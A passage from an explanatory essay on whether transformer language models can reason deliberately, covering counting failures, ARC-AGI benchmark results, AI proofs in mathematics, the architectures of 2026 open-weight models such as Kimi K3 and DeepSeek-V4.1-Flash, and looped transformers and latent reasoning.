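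The review also relies largely on tests of models from 2023 to 2025. In Live Science's *'Not how you build a digital mind'*, Song said that scaling alone was unlikely to fix every failure and that human-level reasoning might need architectural innovations. He also listed interaction with the physical world and better training for robustness as possible remedies. Federico Nanni of the Alan Turing Institute went further, saying that "we've basically found the limits of transformers". The review doesn't establish this, because failures that better training could remove are not limits of the architecture.

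Counting has nonetheless remained a weakness. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that one leading model counted the items in a list almost perfectly up to 317 and then failed abruptly. All 294 fitted measurements showed the same kind of drop. In 77 models that could run with or without reasoning, switching reasoning on made no difference to the median model's limit, although reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens. This is surprising, since a model could number the items as it reasons.

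The limit also depended heavily on which symbol separated the items in the list. One model could count to 89 with commas but only to 19 with section signs (§). If the network couldn't count past some number, the separator shouldn't matter so much.

### The ARC puzzles

In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher François Chollet argued more broadly that language models retrieve stored patterns instead of reasoning, and so fail on problems unlike those in their training data. He thought System 2 would be much harder to achieve than many people expected. His evidence was a set of puzzles that people find easy, on which AI had made little progress in four years. Others replied that the models of the time were poor at visual tasks and had been trained on few of these puzzles, and predicted that AI would soon solve them.

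Chollet had introduced the puzzles in 2019, when he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the test has developed. In ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grids but requires several steps of reasoning. People average about 30 seconds on a puzzle from the first version and about 300 on one from the second.

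At first, results on the ARC-AGI-2 test seemed to confirm Chollet's view. He and his colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that o3, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model, scored 3%. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026).

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small interactive games that come with no stated rules or goal. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists exploration, planning, memory and working out the goal among the abilities it was meant to test. The scoring was designed to compare how many actions people and machines need, so that a system can't do well just by trying everything. People could solve every game, while the leading models scored under 1%.

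A model's score depended heavily on the harness, the software around it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, according to Raschka, who writes about the design of language models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of changing the harness but not the model. One setting kept the model's earlier reasoning available from move to move, and the other condensed older material when the context filled up. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with both settings on.

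Two kinds of setup also explain why reports about GPT-6 Astra and its successor seem to conflict:

| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted for OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models, March 2026 | Under 1% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the 62.7%, from a run that cost $26,000. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9% that ARC Prize recorded with the adapted setup (EconoTimes, 2026). TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) correctly reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, but that is only 0.1 percentage points above its predecessor's comparable score. GPT-6.2 Astra improved more on the standard setup, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher still, at 79%, as Mowshowitz reports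 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's own harness, which lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, whereas the models of March had scored almost nothing. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) is right that an adapted harness added the last 37 points, but that harness probably gives less outside help than the word suggests. If it works like the settings OpenAI described in July, it mainly lets the model reread its own reasoning. A transformer carries any long calculation forward by rereading its reasoning, and it can't do this in a setup that discards the reasoning after each move.

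These scores are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can only retrieve stored answers, but they don't show that the models learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which Chollet's definition requires. Developers may have trained their models on many similar games, and $26,000 is a lot to spend on puzzles that untrained people can solve. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* treats cost as part of the measure of intelligence for this reason.

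### The mathematics of 2026

Research mathematics is a harder test of the same claim, because a model can't retrieve a proof that doesn't yet exist. In July, OpenAI noted the contrast between GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results on ARC-AGI-3 and its proof of the cycle double cover conjecture. Under this long-standing conjecture, every network that can't be split by cutting a single link has a collection of loops that together cover each link exactly twice. When Koplow and colleagues gave the same model 127 terms of a sequence and no code, it found the next term in only three of 100 attempts. Failure at a simple but laborious task is evidently a poor predictor of failure at hard reasoning.

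A larger result followed on 8 September, when OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, as Koplow and colleagues mention. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems and concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. The solution shows that a flow that starts out smooth can break down in a finite time.

On 6 October, OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version that the proof-checking program Lean can verify. The conjecture concerns problems whose best answer seems to take too long to find, so people settle for a good one. An example is dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A standard method always achieves at least about 88% of the best possible number. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is as hard as solving the problem exactly. In *The Mathocalypse*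 (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model was only matching patterns from its training data.

AI's success on open mathematics problems does not appear to be limited to those where it can search through huge numbers of candidates for a counterexample. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by a blogger who writes as djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025.

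The proofs are also relevant to the argument that errors must pile up. A long proof fails if one essential step is wrong, so a system that recovered from mistakes only by luck would rarely finish one. But a system doing mathematics has many ways to catch mistakes, such as testing a claim on small cases, proving it in a second way or submitting it to a program such as Lean. These checks all raise c in the formula from Dziri and colleagues. Evaluating 4,000 terms by hand offers fewer of them.

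### What the successes can refute

A system's success refutes a claim about transformers only if that system is a transformer. OpenAI hasn't published the design of GPT-6 Astra or of the internal model that proved the Unique Games Conjecture. Press reports say that Astra passes its hidden states through the same layers more than once, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. Raschka thinks the reports are probably right but credits the model's performance mainly to better training and data. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that specialised entries in an open competition also passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, so a high score there doesn't require a general-purpose language model.

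Whether tools matter depends on the claim being tested. A model that succeeds by running code doesn't refute the claim that a network can't reliably carry out thousands of exact steps by itself, and the results from Koplow and colleagues support that claim for two leading models of 2026. The same results count against the claim that machines need a new architecture to solve such problems, because adding a code interpreter leaves the network unchanged. People also use calculators for this kind of work, and we don't conclude that they can't deliberate.

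The failures are also hard to interpret, because neither Dziri and colleagues nor Shojaee and colleagues trained a different architecture on the same data for comparison. The failures could therefore come from the architecture, the training or the difficulty of the task. The most plausible architectural fault is the one Raju and Netrapalli propose, that attention becomes less precise as the context grows. This would make long calculations unreliable in any model that depends heavily on attention, so a design that reduced the imprecision could be useful even if transformers can already reason well.

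These results leave little support for the view that language models can't deliberate about new problems that fit in their context. Whether they also show that the transformer is sufficient depends on how much of the 2017 design remains in the models that achieved them.

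## How far have leading models moved from the original transformer?

The original 2017 transformer was a translation system with two stacks of six layers, one to read a sentence and one to write its translation. Each layer used full attention, which lets each position draw information from every position available to it. Later language models kept only the writing stack and made it much deeper. The leading open-weight models of late 2026 still have this overall shape, but their developers have changed almost everything inside the layers, mostly to reduce the computing resources needed to process long texts.

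Outsiders can check this because the weights and configuration files of these models are public. *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery* (Raschka) describes a collection of 93 diagrams and fact sheets, from GPT-2 to current models. Raschka (2026) observes in *My Workflow for Understanding LLM Architectures* that companies' technical reports have become less detailed. The published weights supply some of the missing details.

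Three Chinese models show the range of current designs. The figures come from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) and model card, Alibaba's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), and DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

| Model | Released | Weights | Weights used per token | How layers consult earlier text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 69 layers of linear attention, 24 of full attention |
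| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | 125 billion | 6 billion | Three layers of linear attention for each layer of sparse attention |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 552 billion | 8 billion when reading, 16 billion when writing | Sparse attention in 38 of 40 layers |

### Mixture of experts

In the original design, every token passes through the same feedforward network in a given layer. A mixture of experts replaces that network with many smaller ones, the experts. A router scores the experts against the token's vector x, and the layer runs only those with the highest scores:

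output = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), summed over the chosen experts

Here Eᵢ is expert i and gᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives it. For each token, Kimi K3 chooses 16 of 896 experts and uses about 4% of its weights. The model can therefore store far more knowledge without more computation per token. Each token still passes through the same number of layers, so a mixture of experts adds no serial depth.

### Compressed and sparse attention

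Full attention takes a lot of computation and memory on long texts. To read a million tokens, each attention lookup in each layer compares queries with keys about 500 billion times, and the key-value cache grows with every token. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that the original transformer could in principle handle any context length, but that its memory demands would leave the processors almost idle beyond a fairly short one. Since 2019, developers have shrunk the cache by letting parallel lookups share keys and values, and later by compressing them.

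Sparse attention also reduces the number of comparisons. A small network, the indexer, scores the earlier entries, and the main attention uses only the highest-scoring ones. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each token attends to 512 selected entries and a window of recent tokens. Some layers reuse entries or selections from earlier layers. The cache takes 890 bytes per token, or about 0.9 gigabytes for a million tokens, whereas DeepSeek's first model would have needed about 390 gigabytes. When the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million, the computation needed to generate each new token rises by only a quarter.

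The GLM models from the Chinese company Z.ai use similar methods. *SparDA* (2026) describes GLM-5.1 as a mixture-of-experts model with 754 billion weights and DeepSeek-style sparse attention. In its successor, GLM-5.2, four layers share one indexer, according to *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026).

DeepSeek gave up some depth to save money. While V4.1-Flash reads a prompt, most tokens pass through only the first 20 of its 40 layers, and the upper layers take their long-range keys and values from the output of layer 20. DeepSeek found that this nearly halved the cost of reading and left performance about the same. If lack of depth within a pass were the main limit on these models, the change would probably have hurt performance more.

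A change made to reduce the compute needed for long contexts can still improve reasoning by giving the model room for more written steps. A chain of thought has to fit in the context, and the model rereads it at every step. When DeepSeek extended the maximum context to a million tokens during reinforcement learning, the model did better on extremely long tasks.

### Hybrids

Hybrid models depart further from the original design. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model from early 2026, has 24 layers, and *TinyCeNN-LM* (2026) lists the six that use full attention: every fourth one. The other 18 use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention. As *TokenGate* (2026) explains, these layers have no attention weights at all. They carry a table of numbers, S, from token to token and update it with each new key k and value v:

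Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜeₜᵀ, where eₜ = vₜ − (αₜSₜ₋₁)ᵀkₜ

The gate α controls how much of the old table the layer keeps. The error e is the difference between the new value and the one the table already holds for that key, and β controls how much of this error the layer writes. Suppose the table holds 3 for some key and the new value is 5. Simple linear attention would add them and store 8. Gated DeltaNet with α and β close to 1 corrects the entry to about 5. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a refinement, used in Kimi K3, that lets different parts of the table fade at different rates.

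The table stays the same size however long the text is, so it can't hold everything exactly. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) measured the effect of this limit by training 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, each on one or two trillion tokens, and comparing transformers with three kinds of purely linear model. The best linear models matched or beat the transformers on standard tests. But every linear model did worse than the transformers of its size when asked for a person's birth year from a few short statements interleaved with 500 unrelated tokens. Allen-Zhu suggests that this weakness may be the real reason hybrids keep some attention layers.

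Gated DeltaNet layers are recurrent, but they don't supply the serial depth that transformers lack. Their gates and keys don't depend on the table, so a computer can merge successive updates in parallel, just as it can merge neighbouring swaps in the cup puzzle. Exchanging two stored items in a single update would require β = 2, but Qwen's models keep β between 0 and 1. The designers chose these layers for efficiency and did not configure them for this kind of step-by-step tracking.

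Hybrids may nonetheless learn better. The Qwen team trained three versions of a model with 25 billion weights on the same 480 billion tokens. One used full attention in every layer. The other two used it in only a quarter of their layers. For the remaining layers, one used Gated DeltaNet and the other used attention limited to the last 128 tokens.

| Test | Full attention | Short-window hybrid | Gated DeltaNet hybrid |
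|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 49.4% | 45.5% | 54.0% |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 63.8% | 65.9% | 68.7% |
| EvalPlus (programming) | 51.0% | 52.1% | 49.7% |
| Average of nine tests | 49.9% | 51.2% | 53.8% |

This is the best evidence here that changing the attention layers improves reasoning scores as well as efficiency. But it doesn't show which component helped, as the team acknowledges. Gated DeltaNet layers include a short convolution, a simple operation that mixes each token with its neighbours. Ordinary transformers also improved when Allen-Zhu added similar mixing and adjusted how they encode position. With such mixing, the simplest linear model matched Gated DeltaNet. So part of Qwen's gain may come from a small addition that any transformer could have.

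### Are hybrids already a fundamental change?

Qwen3.5 has arguably moved beyond the original transformer, since three quarters of its layers are linear layers that do not use the 2017 design's attention mechanism. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls these linear layers the backbone of the model. Removing them multiplied its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by more than 35,000, whereas removing the attention layers multiplied it by about 82. The comparison is uneven because there are three times as many linear layers, and an 82-fold increase also ruins a model. The same source reports that a one-to-one ratio of linear to attention layers wasted memory and a seven-to-one ratio hurt recall, which suggests that both kinds of layer are necessary.

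A hybrid is harder to place among the three grades of departure than the other changes, because it falls between a modified transformer and a replaced one. It keeps the stack, the feedforward networks and some attention, but uses a different core mechanism in most layers.

| Change | Models | Grade | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, GLM | Modified | Cost |
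| Compressed or sparse attention | DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM | Modified | Cost and context length |
| Linear attention in most layers | Qwen, Kimi | Between modified and replaced | Cost and context length |
| Lookup tables for short token sequences | DeepSeek, Qwen | Extended | More stored knowledge for little computation |
| Links to earlier groups of layers | Kimi | Modified | Better use of depth and training compute |

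The lookup tables, which DeepSeek calls Engram, hold vectors for sequences of two to four tokens. The model can't write to them while running, so they add knowledge but no working memory. Kimi's links come closer to aiding reasoning. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that K3's layers can instead draw selectively on the original input and summaries of earlier groups of layers, up to nine sources in all. Later layers may then recover an intermediate result from an early layer more easily, although this too adds no layers.

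None of the changes in the table was made mainly for step-by-step reasoning. Looping does add serial depth, and ByteDance's small Ouro-Thinking 2.6B, in Raschka's LLM Architecture Gallery, uses it. Many other developers have settled on similar ways to save computation. *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (Raschka, 2026) lists Meta's Muse Spark Open, a mixture of experts with 816 billion weights that combines local and global attention, and Fireworks' Ember-1, which reuses K3's entire architecture.

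### How the open models score

Open-weight models provide the cleanest test of whether a modified transformer can reason deliberately, because their architectures are public. DeepSeek compared its model with others at their highest reasoning settings, on benchmarks including Humanity's Last Exam, MathArena Apex, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0. Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level questions from many fields, MathArena Apex has very hard competition problems, DeepSWE has software engineering tasks, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 has long computer tasks that need expert scientific knowledge.

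| Test | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 5 (closed) | GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 90.9% | 92.9% | 88.1% | 93.4% | 94.1% |
| MathArena Apex | 65.6% | 65.6% | – | – | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 36.8% | 43.5% | 42.0% (text questions only) | 56.3% | 44.5% |
| The same, with tools | 63.9% | 59.8% | 62.5% | 63.6% | – |
| DeepSWE | 74.2% | 67.5% | 66.9% | 74.0% | 73.0% |
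| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 31.2% | 12.6% | 37.9% | 51.8% | 39.9% |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3 both solve about two thirds of the Apex problems. DeepSeek's model has attention in every layer, while Kimi K3 uses linear attention in three quarters of its layers, so solving such problems evidently doesn't require the hybrid design. DeepSeek describes its model as a transformer and reports that its post-training, including reinforcement learning, used no new algorithms, only better data and more tasks.

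How far DeepSeek's model trails the closed models depends on the test. Without tools, it is almost 20 points behind Claude Opus 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, but with tools the two are level. This suggests that the smaller model's errors more often come from missing knowledge, which it can look up, than from weak reasoning. But Terminal-Bench 4.0 also gives models a computer, and the 20-point gap remains there. DeepSeek attributes this to missing expert knowledge, too. *K2-Horizon* (2026), on another family of open models, likewise finds the main gap in expert-level scientific reasoning.

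Open models also trail closed ones on long tasks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that in a cyberattack exercise with many steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 finished the exercise in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished it in six or seven. A small difference in reliability at each step can produce a gap like this, as the Tower of Hanoi results showed. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models than those in the table, so the open models are now further behind than it suggests.

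No single design leads among the open models. In the tests for *K2-Horizon*, GLM-5.2 was far ahead on CritPt, a set of advanced scientific problems, while Inkling scored highest on factual knowledge and MiniMax-M3 was best at avoiding made-up facts. These models differ in size, data and training as well as architecture, so the results don't show which architecture is best.

### How much progress comes from architecture?

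Controlled experiments can separate these causes better. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) starts from an earlier estimate that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. It measures efficiency by compute-equivalent gain, which is tenfold if a new method predicts text as accurately as the old one with a tenth of the computation.

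Researchers trained small models of three kinds: a modern transformer, a "retro" transformer, and an LSTM, the recurrent network that was standard before the transformer. The retro transformer lacked several improvements made since 2017, including newer activation functions, normalisation and ways of encoding position. As computation increased, the modern and retro transformers improved at almost the same rate, but the transformer's lead over the LSTM grew, from 7.9-fold at an easy accuracy target to 29-fold at a harder one.

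Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these trends to a training run of about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations, which is where the overall trend for notable models stood in 2023:

| Source of the gain | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with the transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold |
| Other improvements, including mixture of experts | 2.6-fold |
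| Total | About 3,360-fold |

The transformer accounts for 72% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, which is used because the gains multiply. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test mixture of experts themselves, so they took its gain of about twofold from other studies.

Both sides of the dispute can use this result. Changes inside the transformer contributed little, so progress since 2017 hardly depended on finding better architectures. But by far the largest gain came from replacing one architecture with another, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may also depend on fundamentally new designs. A successor whose advantage grows with scale might be hard to recognise because it could look unimpressive in small experiments.

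These numbers are uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, while the conclusions concern training runs roughly 100,000 or more times larger. That experimental study also measures how well models predict text and leaves out reinforcement learning and longer thinking.

To compare architecture with data, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one public model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models with combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Newer data produced a 12-fold gain in efficiency and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. The recipes include training methods such as optimisers, so architecture alone must account for less than the 3.7-fold gain.

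Patel and Han argue that work on models mattered, mainly because it made huge amounts of computation usable at all. Their examples include mixture of experts and sparse attention. Small experiments with short texts can't detect this benefit. Moonshot AI estimates a gain of about 2.5-fold from its Kimi K2 model to K3, a recent large model, but that figure combines the effects of the new architecture with those of better data and training.

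The most telling evidence on reasoning may be a report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. The claim comes from *RL environments and RL for science*, by the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, and OpenAI has not confirmed it. If it is right, 18 months of rapid progress in reasoning came from further training, with the architecture essentially unchanged.

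### What is unknown about closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the full designs of their leading models, so outsiders don't know how many layers they have, whether they are hybrids, or whether the reports of looping in GPT-6 Astra are true. Unpublished techniques can matter a great deal. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that some developers get many times more out of the same computation than others do, though it can't determine how much of the difference is architectural.

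Open models limit how much a secret architecture could explain. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash matches GPT-5.6 Sol on DeepSWE, so that level of performance requires nothing beyond DeepSeek's published design, whatever OpenAI's model contains. This would hold even if an open model had learned partly from the output of closed ones, since it still produces its answers with its own network. However, an undisclosed architecture may have helped OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal models solve open mathematical problems in 2026.

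## Is a model that loops through its own layers a new architecture?

Most modifications to the transformer don't change the number of steps in a forward pass. A looped transformer increases that number by sending each token's hidden state, the vector the layers work on, through the same layers more than once.

### From Universal Transformers to Nanbeige

The idea of looping a model through its own layers is almost as old as the transformer. *Universal Transformers* (2018) observes that recurrent networks have an inductive bias towards repeating an operation that a stack of distinct layers lacks. Ordinary transformers struggled to copy strings or draw simple logical inferences when the inputs were longer than those in training. To address this, the paper proposes a network that repeatedly applies a single block of attention and feedforward computation to all positions in parallel.

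After each step, a small learned function gave every position a halting probability, and the model stopped processing a position once its running total passed a threshold. The model could therefore spend more steps on harder tokens. According to *Universal Transformers*, this design beat standard transformers on a range of algorithmic and language tasks and is Turing-complete under certain assumptions.

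Learned halting proved troublesome. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) notes that later versions tended to drop it. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) tested it on deciding whether one point in a network can be reached from another. The number of steps the model took barely grew with the length of the route, and for routes of eight links or more its answers were no better than chance.

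Nanbeige4.2-3B, which the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin released in July 2026, is a simpler and more recent example. This small open-weight model has 22 blocks, each with its own weights. When a hidden state leaves block 22, it goes back to block 1 and through the whole stack again, so the 22 blocks make 44 block applications. Raschka compares this with a conventional transformer of 44 separate blocks:

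| | 22 blocks, used once | 22 blocks, used twice | 44 separate blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block applications per token | 22 | 44 | 44 |
| Sets of block weights to store | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| Computation in the blocks, relative to one pass | 1 | About 2 | About 2 |
| Sets of keys and values to store per token | 22 | 44 | 44 |

Looping halves the memory needed for the blocks' weights compared with 44 separate blocks, but it saves almost no computation and doesn't shrink the key-value cache. Block 1 has the same weights on both passes, but it receives a different hidden state the second time, so it produces different keys and values, and the model has to store both sets. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) reports that sharing one set between the passes halved the cache but consistently lost some of the improvement, so the developers kept both.

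The extra memory that looping needs is noticeable on small machines. Halloran (2026), in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, found that the second pass effectively doubled the peak memory that attention needs, and had to process prompts in chunks to fit longer texts into 32 gigabytes. Each extra pass also adds computation, contrary to the report by Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, that looping makes models cheaper by reducing the computing power for each prompt. A looped model could still be cheaper to run if it replaced a larger model or wrote fewer tokens.

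### Recurrence over depth and over tokens

A looped transformer is recurrent, but in a different direction from the recurrent networks that came before the transformer. The two kinds of update look like this:

recurrent network: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

looped transformer: sᵢ = R(sᵢ₋₁)

In the recurrent network, t counts tokens. The state h passes from each token to the next, so the chain of computation gets longer as the network reads. In the looped transformer, i counts passes over the same text. After the last pass, the model outputs a token and, as in any transformer, only that token is fed back from the top of the stack to the bottom.

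Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes that restriction. The model uses the hidden state from its last layer directly as the next input, without choosing a word. After several of these continuous thoughts, it goes back to writing text. While multiplying 47 by 89, for example, it could carry forward something that stands for 3760 without writing the number.

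A hidden state can hold much more information than a token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most 17 bits, while a vector of 5,280 16-bit numbers can hold more than 84,000, though a model may be able to use only a small part of that capacity. Wang's account of hidden reasoning suggests that written tokens might be a bottleneck. If they are, Coconut addresses the problem directly, while looping only adds computation between one token and the next.

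Researchers call both methods latent reasoning because they move intermediate steps from text into hidden states. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) separates methods that produce hidden thoughts one after another from its own, which refines a fixed set of them together over several loops. If each thought depends on the one before, the computer has to calculate them in order during training. A looped transformer can still process every position of a training text at once, and only its loops have to run in order.

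Some designs fall in between, such as the Full-bandwidth transformer from August 2026. Raschka describes it as writing tokens as usual but mixing the previous token's final hidden state into the next input. With this change, a base model with a billion weights used shorter reasoning on competition problems and was at least as accurate. Its reasoning was no longer shorter after the researchers trained it to follow instructions.

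### How loops can replace written steps

Loops can do the work of a chain of thought, at least in principle. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, proved this for any transformer with L layers that reads n tokens and writes m steps of reasoning. A looped transformer with only a few more than L layers can produce the same output in m loops, provided that m blank tokens follow the input:

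output of the original after m written steps = output of the looped model on (input, m blanks) after m loops

The looped model also needs a few more attention heads, and its vectors have to be wider by an amount that grows with log(n + m).

The model stores its results in the blank tokens. It counts its loops, and on each loop it changes one new blank and leaves the rest of the text as it was. Attention fetches the result from the previous position, and the feedforward network converts it into the vector for the token that the original model would have written. The blanks gradually fill with the chain of thought, without the model writing any words.

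This construction doesn't reduce serial work, because it replaces a thousand written steps with a thousand loops. No large looped model runs nearly that many. Loops do better on problems that can be partly split up, such as the puzzle of the five cups. Saunshi and colleagues proved that a single layer can merge n swaps pair by pair in about log₂ n loops, so a thousand swaps take about ten loops instead of a thousand written steps. The layer's feedforward network has to store the result of combining each pair of rearrangements, which for five cups means a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries.

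A model benefits from this result only if it uses more loops on longer problems. Nanbeige4.2-3B always makes two passes. For the theory's purposes, it is a 44-layer transformer in which some layers share weights, and a single forward pass has the same limits as before. A model that can vary its number of loops is different because its depth is not fixed.

### Better reasoning or fewer weights?

Saunshi and colleagues also tested the effect of depth separately from that of extra weights. In one experiment, small transformers had to add 32 three-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. A single layer got none right. The same layer looped 12 times got 99.6% right, almost as many as 12 separate layers, with a twelfth of the weights. *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms* (2023) had already found that looping could match a standard transformer with far fewer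 weights on a statistical task, fitting a line to data given in the prompt.

Language is a harder test, since a language model also has to store facts. Saunshi and colleagues trained models of up to a billion weights on 250 billion tokens of text and compared three of them closely:

| | 12 layers, used once | 12 layers, used twice | 24 separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 8.16 | 7.90 | 7.40 |
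| Factual questions from memory | 8.2% | 9.3% | 11.2% |
| Math word problems | 26.7% | 34.3% | 29.3% |
| Simple reasoning exercises | 35.7% | 51.2% | 47.5% |

The simple exercises include following a chain of assignments, such as working out y from "x = 6, y = x". On these and on the word problems, the looped model beat a model that had twice as many layers and used the same amount of computation, but it was worse at predicting text and recalling facts. Stored knowledge seems to depend on the number of weights, while these kinds of reasoning depend more on how many steps the network takes. Raschka describes a separate 2025 study, which similarly found that reusing blocks barely changed how much a model could memorise but improved its multi-step mathematics.

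Another experiment by Saunshi and colleagues suggests that the loop may not be necessary. They trained an ordinary 24-layer model with a penalty that pushed each group of four layers to resemble the next. Its score rose to 36.4% on the word problems and 57.2% on the exercises, and it predicted text as well as before. Other settings of the penalty gave smaller gains. The benefit apparently comes from applying similar operations repeatedly, which a standard transformer can learn to do if training encourages it.

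The best-known large experiment let the number of loops vary. In 2025, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a model with 3.5 billion weights on 800 billion tokens. Two layers at the bottom, P, turn the text x into vectors. Four layers in the middle, R, form the loop, and two layers at the top, C, produce the probabilities p for the next token:

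e = P(x), sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1, …, r, p = C(sᵣ)

The loop starts from random numbers, s₀, and receives the original input e on every pass. With r = 32, the model's eight layers unfold into 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132. The researchers picked a random number of loops for each training text so that the model would work with many different numbers when answering. They ran it with up to 64. The table gives the results for two tests, HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, and ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles:

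| Loops | Layers in sequence | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 43.5% | 28.0% |
| 8 | 36 | 58.5% | 35.2% |
| 16 | 68 | 64.7% | 37.7% |
| 32 | 132 | 65.2% | 38.2% |

Going from 16 loops to 32 improved results very little on these tests. Looping helped most on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems for which the model wrote out its working. The model solved almost none of them with one loop and 35% to 42% with 32, depending on how strictly the researchers marked the format. With 64 loops and weights averaged over the last part of training, it solved 47%.

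The number of loops could also vary. Geiping and colleagues stopped the model once another loop hardly changed the probabilities for the next token, a rule that needed no extra training. Moral dilemmas took 3.5 more loops on average than high-school mathematics questions. This is much closer than a fixed number of loops to the way a person thinks longer about some questions than others, though more loops don't necessarily mean better thought.

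To measure what looping contributed, the researchers trained a model with the same number of weights but no loop. After 180 billion tokens, it solved about 2% of the GSM8K problems, while the looped model solved about 10%. But the looped model had used far more computation. The researchers estimated that training it took nearly as much arithmetic as training an ordinary transformer with 32 billion weights.

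They didn't train an ordinary model with that much computation, but they call for such a comparison. Their results do include a rough substitute, an early version of the open 32-billion-weight model OLMo 2 that had also been trained on 800 billion tokens.

| Test | Looped model, 3.5 billion weights | OLMo 2, 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 28% | 28% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.6% | 5.7% |
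| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 31.4% | 59.5% |
| HellaSwag | 65.2% | 79.9% |

The looped model, with about a ninth as many weights as the other model, kept up with it in mathematics but fell far behind on tests that depend more on knowledge. That fits what Saunshi and colleagues found. However, the two models learned from different texts, and a larger share of mathematics or code in the looped model's training could produce the same pattern.

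### The case for only a few loops

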